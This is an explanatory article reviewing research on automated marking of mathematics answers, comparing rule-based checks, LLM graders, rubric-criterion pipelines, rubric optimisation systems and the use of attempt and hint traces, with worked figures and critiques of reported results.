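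The grader was therefore about 99.4% accurate, against 97% for GPT-4 on the AMMORE answers, but the two tests are not equally hard. The constructed answers are tidy, and few resemble what a 13-year-old types on a phone. Still, the test suggests that arithmetic slips like the one over place value have become rarer, and that a rule may be able to prevent the remaining errors.

### Checking the claims about Rori

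Henkel and colleagues report that Rori's software produced no false positives (wrong answers marked as correct), but their reviewers could not have found any because they inspected only answers labelled "wrong" or "other". Any wrong answer the software accepted would still be listed as correct in the dataset. The precision and recall of the text-processing method in the experiment imply that it accepted roughly 1,500 hard answers, about 90 of which the reviewers had labelled wrong.

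The paper also reports that about 1% of the software's verdicts were false negatives, but the 1,186 cases are 2.2% of the 53,031 answers and about 3.4% of the 34,668 correct ones.

The overall improvement is less clear. The 2025 paper reports that chain-of-thought prompting correctly scored 97% of the answers on which the rules had failed, and raised overall accuracy from 96% to 97%. In the results, however, 96% and 97% are accuracies on the 4,463 hard answers, most of which text processing also marked correctly. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, an earlier version by Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), has the same accuracy table but reports 92% on the failed cases and an overall rise from 98.7% to 99.9%.

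The rise to 99.9% assumes that the LLM re-marks only the answers that the rules got wrong. A real system cannot identify those answers, so its LLM would have to re-mark every rejected answer, about 16,500 in AMMORE. At the 92% rate, it would accept about 1,090 correct answers that the rules had rejected. It also accepted about 2% of the wrong answers in the hard set. At that rate it would accept about 300 wrong answers, though the real number would probably be lower because many wrong answers are easy to spot. The LLM would still be worth adding, but the gain is smaller than the earlier paper suggests.

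### Letting the LLM read and the rules check

Another design uses the LLM only to translate what the student wrote into a form that a rule can check, as in LeanTutor. *Overview of AI Grading of Physics Olympiad Exams* (2025) points out that if students must type in a computer algebra system's syntax, the examination partly measures how well they know that syntax. Having the LLM translate removes this problem, and limiting it to translation stops it from overruling the answer key. The risk is again that the translation changes the answer.

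In *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used open LLMs to extract equations from 200 typed responses to one Australian Physics Olympiad question. A program then compared these with the equations that human markers had extracted. The best result was 88%, below the 96.5% the researchers wanted. The models dated from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

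The models read too much into some responses and too little into others. Some students mentioned an attachment that the models never received. For one such response, the two largest models both produced the same pair of equations, which the student had not typed. In another response, a student left out brackets in the first line. The markers worked out from the second line where the brackets belonged, but the model copied the first line literally. A good reader has to correct a student's notation without correcting the mathematics, and it can be hard to tell which kind of error the student has made.

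Handwriting makes this harder because a model may correct a student's error while transcribing it. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) built images of false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from recorded pen strokes and asked models to transcribe them. Sometimes a model wrote 333, the correct product. The researchers used each model's other mistakes to estimate how often it would confuse those digits by chance, and nine of ten open models corrected the equations clearly more often than that.

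Recent commercial models did the same, though less often than most of the open ones. In 900 readings, GPT-6 Luna corrected 31 false equations, compared with 4.0 expected by chance, and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 11, compared with 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 10, compared with 2.9, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. When a model corrects a student's false equation, the rule receives a correct equation and gives the student credit for a mistake.

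The open models usually read the same digit correctly when the researchers asked for that digit alone. They also copied typed versions of the equations almost perfectly, correcting at most 0.7% of them. No remedy the researchers tried fixed the problem for more than one model without making its transcriptions less accurate. Typed answers are therefore safer for this design than photographs of handwritten ones.

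A model that reads students' answers is more likely to correct them if it is shown the answer key. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, Grabowski (2026) had models read 3,141 answers from 61 university examinations in which students wrote capital letters in a printed table. A program then scored the letters. Grabowski ran each model with and without the correct letters in its instructions.

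| Model | Wrong answers accepted, without key | Wrong answers accepted, with key | Correct answers rejected, without key | Correct answers rejected, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 11 | 52 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 80 | 144 | 27 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1 | 193 | 239 | 39 |

Without the answer key, the models almost never corrected a wrong letter, probably because the page did not show which letter was right. An equation such as 37 × 9 = 533 contains enough information to work out the correct answer.

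Grabowski prefers to show Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the answer key, because rejecting a correct answer takes away points that the student earned. With the key, three of the 61 examinations would have received a worse grade than they deserved, compared with twelve without it. Students would check their own results and complain if they had lost points, but *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that they usually do not complain about undeserved points. In a competition for limited places, those points would harm other candidates.

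### Having both mark the answer

A system can also have two markers judge every answer and pass disagreements to a person. This helps only if the markers make different mistakes. McGinness and Baumgartner had pairs of LLMs compare their results and try to agree. This raised accuracy slightly but did not remove the invented equations, because both models had invented the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLMs used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

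A rule and an LLM are a better pair because they tend to fail in different ways. In AMMORE, on the estimates above, an LLM re-marking the rejected answers would disagree with the rules about 1,400 times. A person could check those answers instead of all 16,500. This would still miss any mistake that the rules and the LLM shared. For example, if neither examined the working, both would accept a correct final answer that the student reached by invalid steps.

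Grabowski considered a similar check, comparing each model's readings with and without the key, but decided against it for the Gemini model because someone would have had to review dozens of disagreements to find at most 11 wrongly accepted answers. The check would make more sense for GPT-5.2, which wrongly accepted 80 answers.

### How one wrong mark changes a mastery estimate

On a practice platform, each verdict also feeds into an estimate of what the student knows, which may decide the next lesson. In their second experiment, Henkel and colleagues used Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), a common way of making that estimate. BKT assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and it updates the probability of knowing it after every answer. The researchers used the same four parameters for every lesson:

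- The probability that the student knows the skill at the start is 0.4.
- The probability of learning it at each question, T, is 0.05.
- The probability of a slip, S, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill, is 0.299.
- The probability of a lucky guess, G, meaning a right answer from a student who does not, is also 0.299.

If L is the current estimate, the probability that the student knows the skill after a correct answer is

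P = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong answer it is

P = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

The model then accounts for learning by updating the estimate to P + (1 − P)T. For a first correct answer, P = 0.2804 / (0.2804 + 0.1794) = 0.610, and the new estimate is 0.610 + 0.390 × 0.05 = 0.629. The researchers counted a lesson as mastered if the last estimate was at least 0.9, and used only the first attempt at each question.

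The table follows a student who answers every question correctly. In the right-hand column, the system wrongly rejects the third answer.

| After question | All marked correctly | Third answer wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.662 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.924 |

One answer marked wrong takes the student from mastery to 0.662, and it takes two more correct answers to get back above 0.9. Because S and G are equal here, a wrong answer cancels a correct one except for the small allowance for learning. A student whose correct answer is wrongly rejected therefore loses the credit it should have earned and also takes the penalty.

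The effect is much smaller over a whole lesson. A student who gets all ten questions right stays well above 0.9 even if the system rejects one of them. A single wrong rejection matters most for students who stop early or are close to the threshold.

The result also depends on the parameters. A 30% chance of guessing correctly seems high for a question that asks for a typed fraction. If that chance (G) were 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the estimate for the student in the table would reach 0.974 after two answers and fall only to 0.928 after the third was wrongly rejected.

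Repeated grading errors do more damage than isolated ones, and Henkel and colleagues observed that errors clustered around certain students and lessons. In a lesson on writing decimals as fractions, string matching often rejected equivalent fractions. BKT's mastery estimate for one student was 0.913 with human marking and 0.128 with string matching. BKT gives these values after three correct answers and after three wrong ones, so string matching had apparently rejected everything the student entered. Another student gave correct answers in an unexpected format and left two lessons early, then completed all ten questions in a lesson with a clearer format.

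### Did the LLM improve the mastery estimates?

Henkel and colleagues report that the baseline method misjudged mastery for 165 of 2,388 students (6.9%), compared with 61 (2.6%) for chain-of-thought marking. In both cases, they treat the human labels as correct, including the labels on accepted answers that nobody reviewed.

The paper's method section gives the baseline as string matching, the weakest of the six methods, but its results section gives it as text processing. The example lesson uses string matching. If that was the baseline, the LLM was compared with a method that recognised only 39% of the hard correct answers, and Rori's own software was already much better than that. Text processing had a kappa of 0.90 on the hard answers, against 0.93 for the LLM, so the improvement over it would probably be much smaller than the drop from 6.9% to 2.6%. The study also measured only the estimates,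 not whether students learned more.

### Which errors do more harm to learning?

Henkel and colleagues argue that a tutor should avoid false negatives as far as possible, because they can confuse or frustrate a student who works alone. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, also raise a concern about fairness. They had three open LLMs grade matched pairs of answers, and the most affected model's false-negative rate was five percentage points higher for the group representing students who write in non-standard English. They then simulated a tutor that chose questions based on its estimate of each student's ability. Both groups started with the same ability, but the tutor gave the non-standard-English group easier questions. In their mathematical model, once the gap in error rates passed a threshold, the questions became too easy for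 those students to learn from. The researchers have not yet tested this with real learners.

False positives can harm learning too. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced false positives and false negatives. The false positives harmed learning because students were less likely to notice an error when the grader had marked them right. The false negatives harmed only some students, and more engaged students seemed less affected. A tutor that adds an LLM to its rules should therefore count both the wrong and the correct answers that the LLM newly accepts.

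## How does a language model mark written working?

Schaus and Ronval, of the Belgian university UCLouvain, have the LLM make a yes-or-no decision on each rubric criterion, and ordinary code calculates the mark from those decisions. If the LLM returned only a single mark out of 8, a student who got 6 would not know which step had lost them the other two points.

### From scanned page to mark

Their pipeline handles each question on each paper separately:

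1. The software cuts the printed question and the student's handwritten answer out of the scanned page as one image.
2. It sends the image to the LLM with an additive rubric and some general instructions. These tell the LLM to judge each criterion on its own, accept any mathematically equivalent method, forgive small copying slips in intermediate steps and ignore crossed-out work.
3. The LLM returns a justification for the examiner, a paragraph of feedback for the student, and "true" or "false" for each criterion.
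4. Ordinary code adds up the points.

If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, the mark is

S = Σ wᵢ · [criterion i met]

where the bracket is 1 if the LLM finds the criterion met and 0 if it does not.

The software forces the output into a fixed structure with one true-or-false field per criterion, so the LLM cannot skip a criterion or award half of one. In the output that Schaus and Ronval print, the justification comes first and the verdicts last. Each word an LLM writes depends on the words before it, so it has already written out its analysis when it reaches the verdicts. Each request also starts afresh, so a strong answer to one question cannot affect the marking of the next. Human markers, by contrast, tend to give an average script more marks after a run of weak ones.

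Because of the cropping, the LLM doesn't receive any work that a student who runs out of room continues in the margin or on scratch paper. The researchers suggest flagging papers that refer to another page or get an unexpected zero, so that a person can check them.

### The missing negative root

The 8-point trigonometry question mentioned earlier asks for all real solutions of sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. The double-angle formula turns sin²(4x) into 4 sin²(2x) cos²(2x). Moving cos⁴(2x) to the other side and factorising gives sin²(2x) [3 cos²(2x) − 1] = 0. Either sin(2x) = 0 or cos²(2x) = 1/3, and the second case has two branches, cos(2x) = ±√3/3. In the sample script, which an LLM generated to protect real candidates' privacy, the student kept only the positive branch.

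| Criterion | Points | Student's work | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: applies the double-angle formula | 2 | correct | yes |
| C2: factorises the equation | 2 | correct | yes |
| C3: solves the first case | 1.5 | x = kπ/2 | yes |
| C4: solves the second case, with both signs | 2 | positive root only | no |
| C5: summarises the solutions and says that k is a whole number | 0.5 | done | yes |

The four criteria the student met are worth 6 points in total. The equation has six solutions from 0° up to but not including 180°, and the student's formulas give four of them, missing those at about 62.6° and 117.4°. A rule that compared the final answer with a key would have awarded no points. The LLM gave the missing root as its reason for withholding C4, and the feedback warns the student about the ± sign in equations of the form X² = c.

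Two features of this mark come from the rubric, not from the LLM. C4 is all or nothing, so a student who solved half of the second case gets the same 0 as one who left it blank. Splitting C4 into two criteria of 1 point each would have raised the mark to 7. C5 requires only a clear summary and the condition on k, so the answer meets it even though the solution set is incomplete.

### Marking Part B

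Part B of the invented task is worth 4 points. A school could divide them like this:

- B1 (2 points): rewrites the equation in a form that gives the roots, such as a correct factorisation.
- B2 (1 point): states both roots.
- B3 (1 point): states, in words or symbols, why the roots follow from that form.

The student factorised correctly and gave both roots but no reason, so the mark is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

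This result depends on the wording of B3. If B3 said "uses the fact that a zero product has a zero factor", an LLM could reasonably accept the student's last line as a use of that fact, and the mark would be 4. B2 also doesn't specify whether a student who wrongly factorised the equation as (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0 and gave the roots 1 and 6 would earn the point. The author can add this follow-through credit by asking for both roots "of the student's own factorised equation", whereas in STACK it needs a separate answer box for each intermediate result.

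Rule-based checks could also handle part of B1. If the working is typed, the LLM only has to find the factorisation, and computer algebra can expand it and compare the result with x² − 5x + 6.

### The entrance examination

Schaus and Ronval tested the pipeline on the June 2026 entrance examination, which has papers in geometry, trigonometry, algebra and analysis (calculus). Teams of four to seven professors and teaching assistants per subject had already given the 1,752 handwritten papers their official marks on Gradescope, a platform where markers click the rubric items that apply to each scanned answer.

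The researchers used an LLM to expand the markers' short notes in those official rubrics into 94 full criteria, then tested the wording on at most five papers per question. The main model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast Google model, which they did not train on marked papers. Schaus developed Gradaly, the software that ran the pipeline, so the evaluation is not independent.

| | Geometry | Analysis | Algebra | Trigonometry |
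|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 435 | 437 | 438 | 442 |
| Maximum mark | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Correlation with human marks | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 1.89 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| Error as a share of the scale | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Bias, in points | −1.10 | +0.53 | −0.09 | −0.67 |
| Same pass-or-fail result | 92.0% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Changed results per 1,000 candidates | 80 | 110 | 114 | 147 |

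The correlations are high and the average errors small, but a candidate needs at least half the marks to pass a paper, so a small error can change the result. Using the LLM's marks would have changed about 200 of the 1,752 pass/fail results across the four subjects. The researchers do not report how many would have changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. In Geometry and Trigonometry the LLM was stricter than the human markers on average, so more of the changes there were probably from pass to fail.

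They report that nearly all the changed results were on papers within 1.5 points of the pass mark, which is hard to reconcile with the Analysis figures. If the marks followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, only about 50 of the 437 papers would be that close to the pass mark of 25 points. The result changed on 48 papers, so nearly every paper in that range would have had to change result. It seems more likely that some of the changes affected candidates further from the pass mark.

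Some disagreement with the official marks is unavoidable, because a second team of human markers would not have reproduced them exactly. The study does not report how often two human teams would have reached different results on the same papers, so it is unclear whether 80 to 147 changes per 1,000 is worse than ordinary marking.

The LLM seemed to apply the rubric sensibly. Across the 94 criteria, the share of papers it marked as meeting a criterion ranged from 3.4% to 92.7%. In an Analysis question on sketching a function, 90.2% of candidates got the point for the first step, finding the domain, but only 23% to 31% got the points for the last steps.

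### Mistakes in the human marks

The researchers looked by hand at the few papers where the LLM and the human markers differed most. On several, the LLM was right and the human marker had made a clerical error, such as clicking "100% correct answer" instead of the neighbouring "question not answered" on a blank page. Candidates who lost marks through such errors had usually noticed when they reviewed their papers, but those who gained marks had not reported it, so the remaining errors mostly favoured candidates.

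Schaus and Ronval conclude that a non-negligible share of the gap between the LLM and the human markers comes from human error. They give no count, but the share appears modest. In Geometry, the differences between the two sets of marks add up to about 820 points. A misclick on a whole question, worth 10 points on average, would account for little more than 1% of that, so it would take dozens to explain most of the gap. The finding is more useful as an argument for using the LLM as a second check on human marks, since a person can quickly settle a large disagreement about a blank page.

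### A more lenient model

The researchers also ran the pipeline with GLM 5.3 Flash, a compact open-weights model that anyone can download and run. A university could therefore use it without sending students' papers to an outside company. In Geometry it came close to Gemini, with a correlation of 0.930 and a bias of −0.28 points.

In Analysis, the model gave an average of 4.85 points out of 50 more than the human markers, which raised the average mark from 20.34 to 25.19, just over the pass mark. Its pass-or-fail results matched the official ones on 77.1% of papers, so 229 of every 1,000 candidates would get a different result. The justifications showed that this happened because the model tended to accept steps that resembled the right formula when a long derivation contained a subtle mistake in the algebra or in a limit. Trigonometry was also difficult for it, with a correlation of 0.769,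 probably because such problems have many valid routes and a single sign can make a step wrong.

A university that tested this model only on Geometry would have had no warning of what happened in Analysis. The study compared only one model of each kind, so it provides little evidence about open-weights models in general.

### Marking the same papers four times

Gemini marked the 435 Geometry papers four times. The intraclass correlation for a single run was 0.991, and two runs differed by 0.58 points out of 40 on average, less than a third of the gap between the LLM and the human markers. Individual candidates saw more variation:

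- 49.0% got exactly the same total in all four runs.
- 93.1% had totals within 3 points of each other, which leaves 30 candidates whose highest and lowest totals were more than 3 points apart.
- 94.7% got the same pass-or-fail result every time. The other 23 candidates passed in some runs and failed in others.

Small inconsistencies add up over a paper. Two runs gave the same verdict on a single criterion 98.4% of the time, but Geometry has 28 criteria. If verdicts changed independently, all 28 would match about 64% of the time (0.984²⁸). Totals were identical in 67.5% of cases. The least stable criteria belonged to an open-ended proof, where the LLM had to decide whether a written argument was sufficient.

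Averaging the four runs barely reduced the error against the human marks. The mean error was 1.87 points, compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for single runs. Most of the disagreement is therefore the same every time, and repeated marking will not remove it. The researchers did not repeat the test in Trigonometry, where agreement with the human marks was weakest.

### Was the feedback about the student's own work?

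Feedback that only paraphrased the rubric would fit any student's answer. To test for this, the researchers showed Gemini a student's answer to the trigonometry question with several feedback paragraphs, one written for that answer and the others for different students, and asked it to rank them by fit. With five paragraphs to choose from, it ranked the right one first for 89.6% of the 442 student papers, against 20% by chance. With two paragraphs, it did so for 95.9%. Most of the errors involved nearly identical and almost complete solutions.

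The test shows that the feedback was specific, but not that it was correct. Gemini had also written the paragraphs, so if it misread a line of handwriting the same way both times, the mistaken feedback would still match. Schaus and Ronval leave to future work the question of whether the feedback helps students learn.

### Does splitting the judgement help?

The trial compared the pipeline with human markers, not with an LLM that gives one overall mark, so it does not show how much the separate criteria contributed. Some evidence comes from a physics study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, in which GPT-4o and four instructors marked 20 handwritten answers to a problem about a thrown stone. One rubric rated six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole answer, and the other was a checklist of particular steps. Marking was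 more consistent with the checklist, but the researchers used each rubric on a different ten answers, so the answers may explain some of the improvement. Agreement was good for strong and weak answers but lower for middling ones, where partial credit matters most.

Results on essays are less favourable to marking by separate criteria. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how often LLMs and people put pairs of essays in the same order, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On one essay task, the open model Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 with a single overall judgement and at most 0.56 on any separate criterion. GPT-4o did better on the separate criteria, but reliably only after the researchers added background and three marked examples. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation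 to Structured Criteria* (2026) also finds that breaking a judgement into parts is not always better.

Marking by separate criteria probably suits mathematical solutions better than essays, because each criterion can correspond to a step in the solution. Separate criteria also show a teacher where a student gained or lost points, even when they do not improve agreement. A model can still misread the page. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) traced most of their best model's errors on individual criteria to transcription.

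### Extracting the evidence first

In the UCLouvain pipeline, the LLM finds and judges the evidence in one step. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses two. The first LLM request extracts the parts of the answer relevant to the rubric and stores them in a structured record. The second receives the record, the rubric and the original answer, and returns the score.

Their example is a science question in which students draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and suggest two improvements. A valid conclusion earns 3 points with two improvements and 2 points with one. One student concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The record contained a valid conclusion and one improvement, the weight, so the score was 2. A teacher who thinks that the type of plastic should count can see at once why the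 student did not get 3, but cannot tell from the record why the LLM left it out.

The score follows directly from such a record and the rubric, so ordinary code could calculate it, as in the UCLouvain pipeline. AutoSCORE uses an LLM instead, partly so that the model can go back to the answer and correct mistakes in the record.

The researchers tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 school answers in science, biology and English, including essays, but none in mathematics. Using GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, they compared it with a single request for a score. Quadratic weighted kappa was higher with AutoSCORE in nine of the twelve combinations of model and subject. For GPT-4o it rose from 0.540 to 0.629 in English and from 0.251 to 0.344 on the essays. Kappa fell in the other three combinations, all with Llama models. Two of these were in biology, where marking mostly means counting key points, so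 the extra step added little. The paper's text also reports higher accuracy on the essays, but its results table shows that GPT-4o's accuracy there fell slightly, from 0.280 to 0.269.

The first step makes mistakes. Two trained annotators checked it on a sample of answers. In science, it matched their judgement of whether the conclusion was valid in 89.9% of cases, but it counted the improvements to the experiment's design correctly in only 71.7%, and a wrong count can affect the score.

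For Part B, the record might contain the factorisation "(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0", the roots 2 and 3, and an empty field for the reason. If the working is typed, a rule could check that each quoted line appears in the student's answer, which would catch evidence the LLM made up.

### Rewriting the rubric from past errors

Rubrics written for teachers leave a lot unstated, and an LLM may fill the gaps differently than a teacher would. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, had a small LLM mark answers to ten short-answer questions with and without the experts' rubrics. On four of the questions, it agreed less with human markers when it had the rubric, although on one of the four the difference was only 0.001.

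GradeOpt, which Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, looks for the missing instructions in the LLM's mistakes. It needs answers that people have already marked, and repeats four steps:

1. The LLM marks a batch of these answers and writes out its reasoning.
2. Given the answers it marked wrongly, the LLM explains each mistake and proposes rules to prevent it.
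3. The LLM edits the current list of rules accordingly.
4. The software tests the new lists on answers it has set aside and keeps the best ones.

The system never changes the experts' rubric, because even a small edit could distort its meaning. It only adds "adaptation rules" below it. In one question, teachers had to say what a student understood about the relationship between an object's height and the length of its shadow. One added rule gives 1 point for any accurate mention of the key idea, even without a detailed analysis.

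The mathematics data came from teachers taking a test of how well they understand students' thinking. Averaged over eight questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.67 with the original rubric to 0.83 with GradeOpt's rules, and its kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.68. Each test set held only about 50 answers, so one answer changes the accuracy on a question by about 0.02.

When the researchers applied the rules to more than 1,300 new teachers' answers to each of two questions, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.70 on the first and from 0.91 to 0.82 on the second. The original rubric did worse, at 0.67 and 0.75. After further training on 100 marked answers from the new group, accuracy on the first question rose to 0.78. The system can give some warning of a drop in accuracy by comparing the LLM's average confidence on the new answers with its confidence during training.

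### Repairing one kind of mistake at a time

GradeOpt tries to correct all kinds of errors together, so a rule that makes marking stricter may conflict with one that makes it more generous. CARO, the system in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, first sorts the errors by type, such as answers worth 0 that the LLM gave 1. It then writes separate rules for the most common types and checks each proposed rule for side effects on the others.

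One question asked elementary pupils how a falcon sees a pigeon. A complete answer has four steps: light reaches the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two steps is worth 2 points, but the LLM gave only 1 point to 24 such answers. CARO added a rule that even one correct step earns 2 points, and these errors fell to 4. However, the LLM then gave 2 points to 9 answers worth 1. A second rule, that vague remarks about seeing do not count as a step, reduced those errors to 5 without bringing back the first kind. Kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55.

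CARO's developers compared the systems on three sets of answers from teachers and school students, all with the small model GPT-4o mini.

| | Original rubric | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Average kappa | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| LLM requests to improve one task's rules | none | about 40,000 | about 8,000 |
| Estimated cost per task | none | about $5 | about $2 |

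Some failures don't show up in the averages. On one yes-or-no criterion in a physics task, CARO raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.90 while kappa stayed at about zero. Nearly all answers got the same verdict on that criterion, and the system was no better than chance at finding the exceptions.

An edit that improves one version of a rubric can make another worse. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), who include some of GradeOpt's developers, made the same edit to two similarly accurate versions of a rubric. It corrected 41 grades and made 10 correct ones wrong in the first version, but corrected 7 and made 23 wrong in the second. They also tested GradeOpt with other models on a set of short answers. Accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with GPT-5 mini but fell slightly, from 55% to 54%, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Rules that work with one model therefore need retesting before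 a school switches to another.

Both systems need many marked answers. GradeOpt used roughly 200 per question for training and selection, while Schaus and Ronval adjusted their criteria by hand on five or fewer. Marking 200 answers first would use up much of the time saved on a one-off examination with 440 candidates. The automatic approach makes more sense for homework questions that a platform sets year after year.

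### Checking the language model's output with a rule

Rules can also check the LLM's output. Yamauchi, Flanagan and colleagues (2025), in *A Rubric-based LLM Automatic Grading of Mathematical Reasoning in Self-explained Answers*, used GPT-4o mini to mark Japanese students' written explanations of their own solutions. The students were aged 13 and 14. The rubric had five yes-or-no items, such as the use of definitions and the setting up of equations. A program counted the verdicts in each output, and if there were not exactly five, the system ran the LLM again, up to five times.

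The researchers compared this program with a second LLM that had the same job. Over 36 outputs, the program made no mistakes and the LLM made three, for an accuracy of 91.7%. A rule is the right tool for counting to five, and the fixed output structure in the UCLouvain pipeline serves the same purpose. Neither check can show whether the verdicts are correct.

The system marked each explanation several times and took the majority verdict on each item to make the verdicts steadier. With seven or more runs, its kappa with the experts' marks settled at about 0.63, close to the 0.67 that the three experts reached among themselves. But the study covered only twelve explanations, or 60 yes-or-no decisions, too few to show that the system marks as consistently as an expert.

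## How do repeated attempts become evidence for a rubric?

Each event in an attempt trace has a time, an action by the student and the software's reply. If the platform tells the invented student only whether each entry is correct, the trace might look like this:

| Event | Time | Student's action | Result of the rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 10:02 | enters "2" | a root, but one is missing |
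| E2 | 10:03 | enters "2 and −3" | −3 is not a root |
| E3 | 10:05 | opens a hint | none |
| E4 | 10:06 | enters "2 and 3" | correct |
| E5 | 10:11 | submits the written solution | none |

Rules can fill in the whole table, which leaves the question of what the events reveal about the student's understanding.

### Why teachers want the trace

Furfaro and Mosciatti (2025) argue in *LLteacher* that students can now skip the recall and application that homework should require, because a chatbot will give them the solution. Correct homework is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it used to be. According to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast summary from November 2026, teachers of large classes see only a small part of their students' thinking, and some of that thinking now happens in chats with AI tutors that teachers do not see.

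A trace does not expose copying by itself. A student who gets the solution from a chatbot and types "2 and 3" at 10:02 leaves a cleaner record than the invented student, and any rule that counts attempts will reward that record. The trace is more useful when the task makes students respond to something, such as a follow-up question about their own working. Even then, a student at home can pass the questions to another AI, as Challen and Zilles (2026) acknowledge about their own chat-based exams in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*.

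### One trace, four marks

Part A of the invented task is worth 4 points. Nobody disputes which entries were right, but the school's rule for counting attempts determines the mark.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Mark for Part A |
|---|---|---|
| The last attempt counts | E4 is correct | 4 |
| The first attempt counts | E1 is incomplete | 0 |
| Each extra attempt costs a point | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| STACK's default penalty | 4 × (1 − 0.2) | 3.2 |

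The last attempt shows what the student can do after feedback and a hint. The first shows what the student could do unaided, which matters more if the school wants to know whether an earlier lesson worked. None of the four rules accounts for the hint at E3, whereas many tutoring systems count a hint request as a wrong first answer.

To choose between these rules, a school needs to know how much an extra attempt or a hint reveals about what a student knows. Researchers have tested this by checking how students do on the next question.

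### The Assistance Model

Wang and Heffernan (2011), in *The “Assistance” Model*, used ASSISTments records from 200 students aged 12 to 14. They grouped the records by the number of attempts and the share of available hints a student needed on one question, then calculated how often students in each group got the next question right.

| Hints used | 1 attempt | 2 to 5 attempts | 6 or more attempts |
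|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.717 | 0.633 |
| Up to half | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.653 |
| More than half, but not all | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.541 |
| All | 0.393 | 0.484 | 0.438 |

Among students who used no hints, those who needed two to five attempts got the next question right almost as often as those who needed one (71.7% against 73.8%). Hints mattered more, especially the last one, which in ASSISTments gives the answer. Students who opened every hint and then answered once got the next question right only 39.3% of the time, probably because many had copied the answer.

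Students who used all the hints but made two to five attempts did better, at 0.484. Wang and Heffernan suggest that alternating between hints and attempts may be a better way to learn. Alternatively, students who try an answer before asking for help may already know more.

If Part A had three hints, the invented student would have used a third of them and made three attempts, which corresponds to 0.693. That is about 6% lower than the 0.738 for a student who was right first time. Taking off half the marks for two extra attempts is therefore much harsher than these figures justify, although a teacher might still do it to discourage guessing.

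The table has limits as a guide to marking. The data include a student's work on a problem set only if the student eventually got three questions in a row right, so the figures leave out students who gave up. The model also ignores which skill a question tests and how hard it is. On its own, it predicted answers less well (AUC 0.612) than Bayesian knowledge tracing (0.733), which uses only first attempts. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.737, so the attempts and hints added only a little.

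### Partial credit for attempts and hints

Ostrow, Wang and Heffernan (2017), in *How Flexible Is Your Data?*, turned attempts and hints into a score for each question. Experts and the creators of ASSISTments chose five possible values after studying how well different penalties predicted later answers. These are examples from their data:

| Attempts | Hints | Student saw the answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
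| 1 | 0 | no | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | no | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | no | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0 |

The invented student made three attempts and used one hint. This falls between two of these rows, so the credit would be 0.7 or 0.3 (2.8 or 1.2 of the 4 points).

The researchers tested whether these partial-credit scores separated strong students from weak ones better than right-or-wrong scores did. They grouped students by earlier accuracy, looked at the first three problems each student tried in a skill, and calculated how many students per group they would need to detect the difference reliably. With partial credit they needed fewer students in 11 of 12 skills. In ASSISTments the reduction averaged 23%. Results varied more in Cognitive Tutor, another mathematics platform, where one skill required 85 students per group with partial credit and 60 with right-or-wrong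 scores.

A score can separate groups well and still be unfair to individuals. In *Toward Improving Student Model Estimates through Assistance Scores*, Rachatasumrit and Koedinger scored each step as the number of errors plus hints. On simulated students, whose hints and errors depended only on ability and practice, this gave better estimates than counting only whether the first attempt was right.

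Results on six sets of real data were mixed. The researchers estimated each student's ability twice, from two halves of the skills, and compared the estimates. The correlation between them averaged 0.784 with right-or-wrong scores, but only 0.495 with errors and hints. Using errors and hints slightly improved the reliability of the estimates of how hard each skill was, from 0.946 to 0.954.

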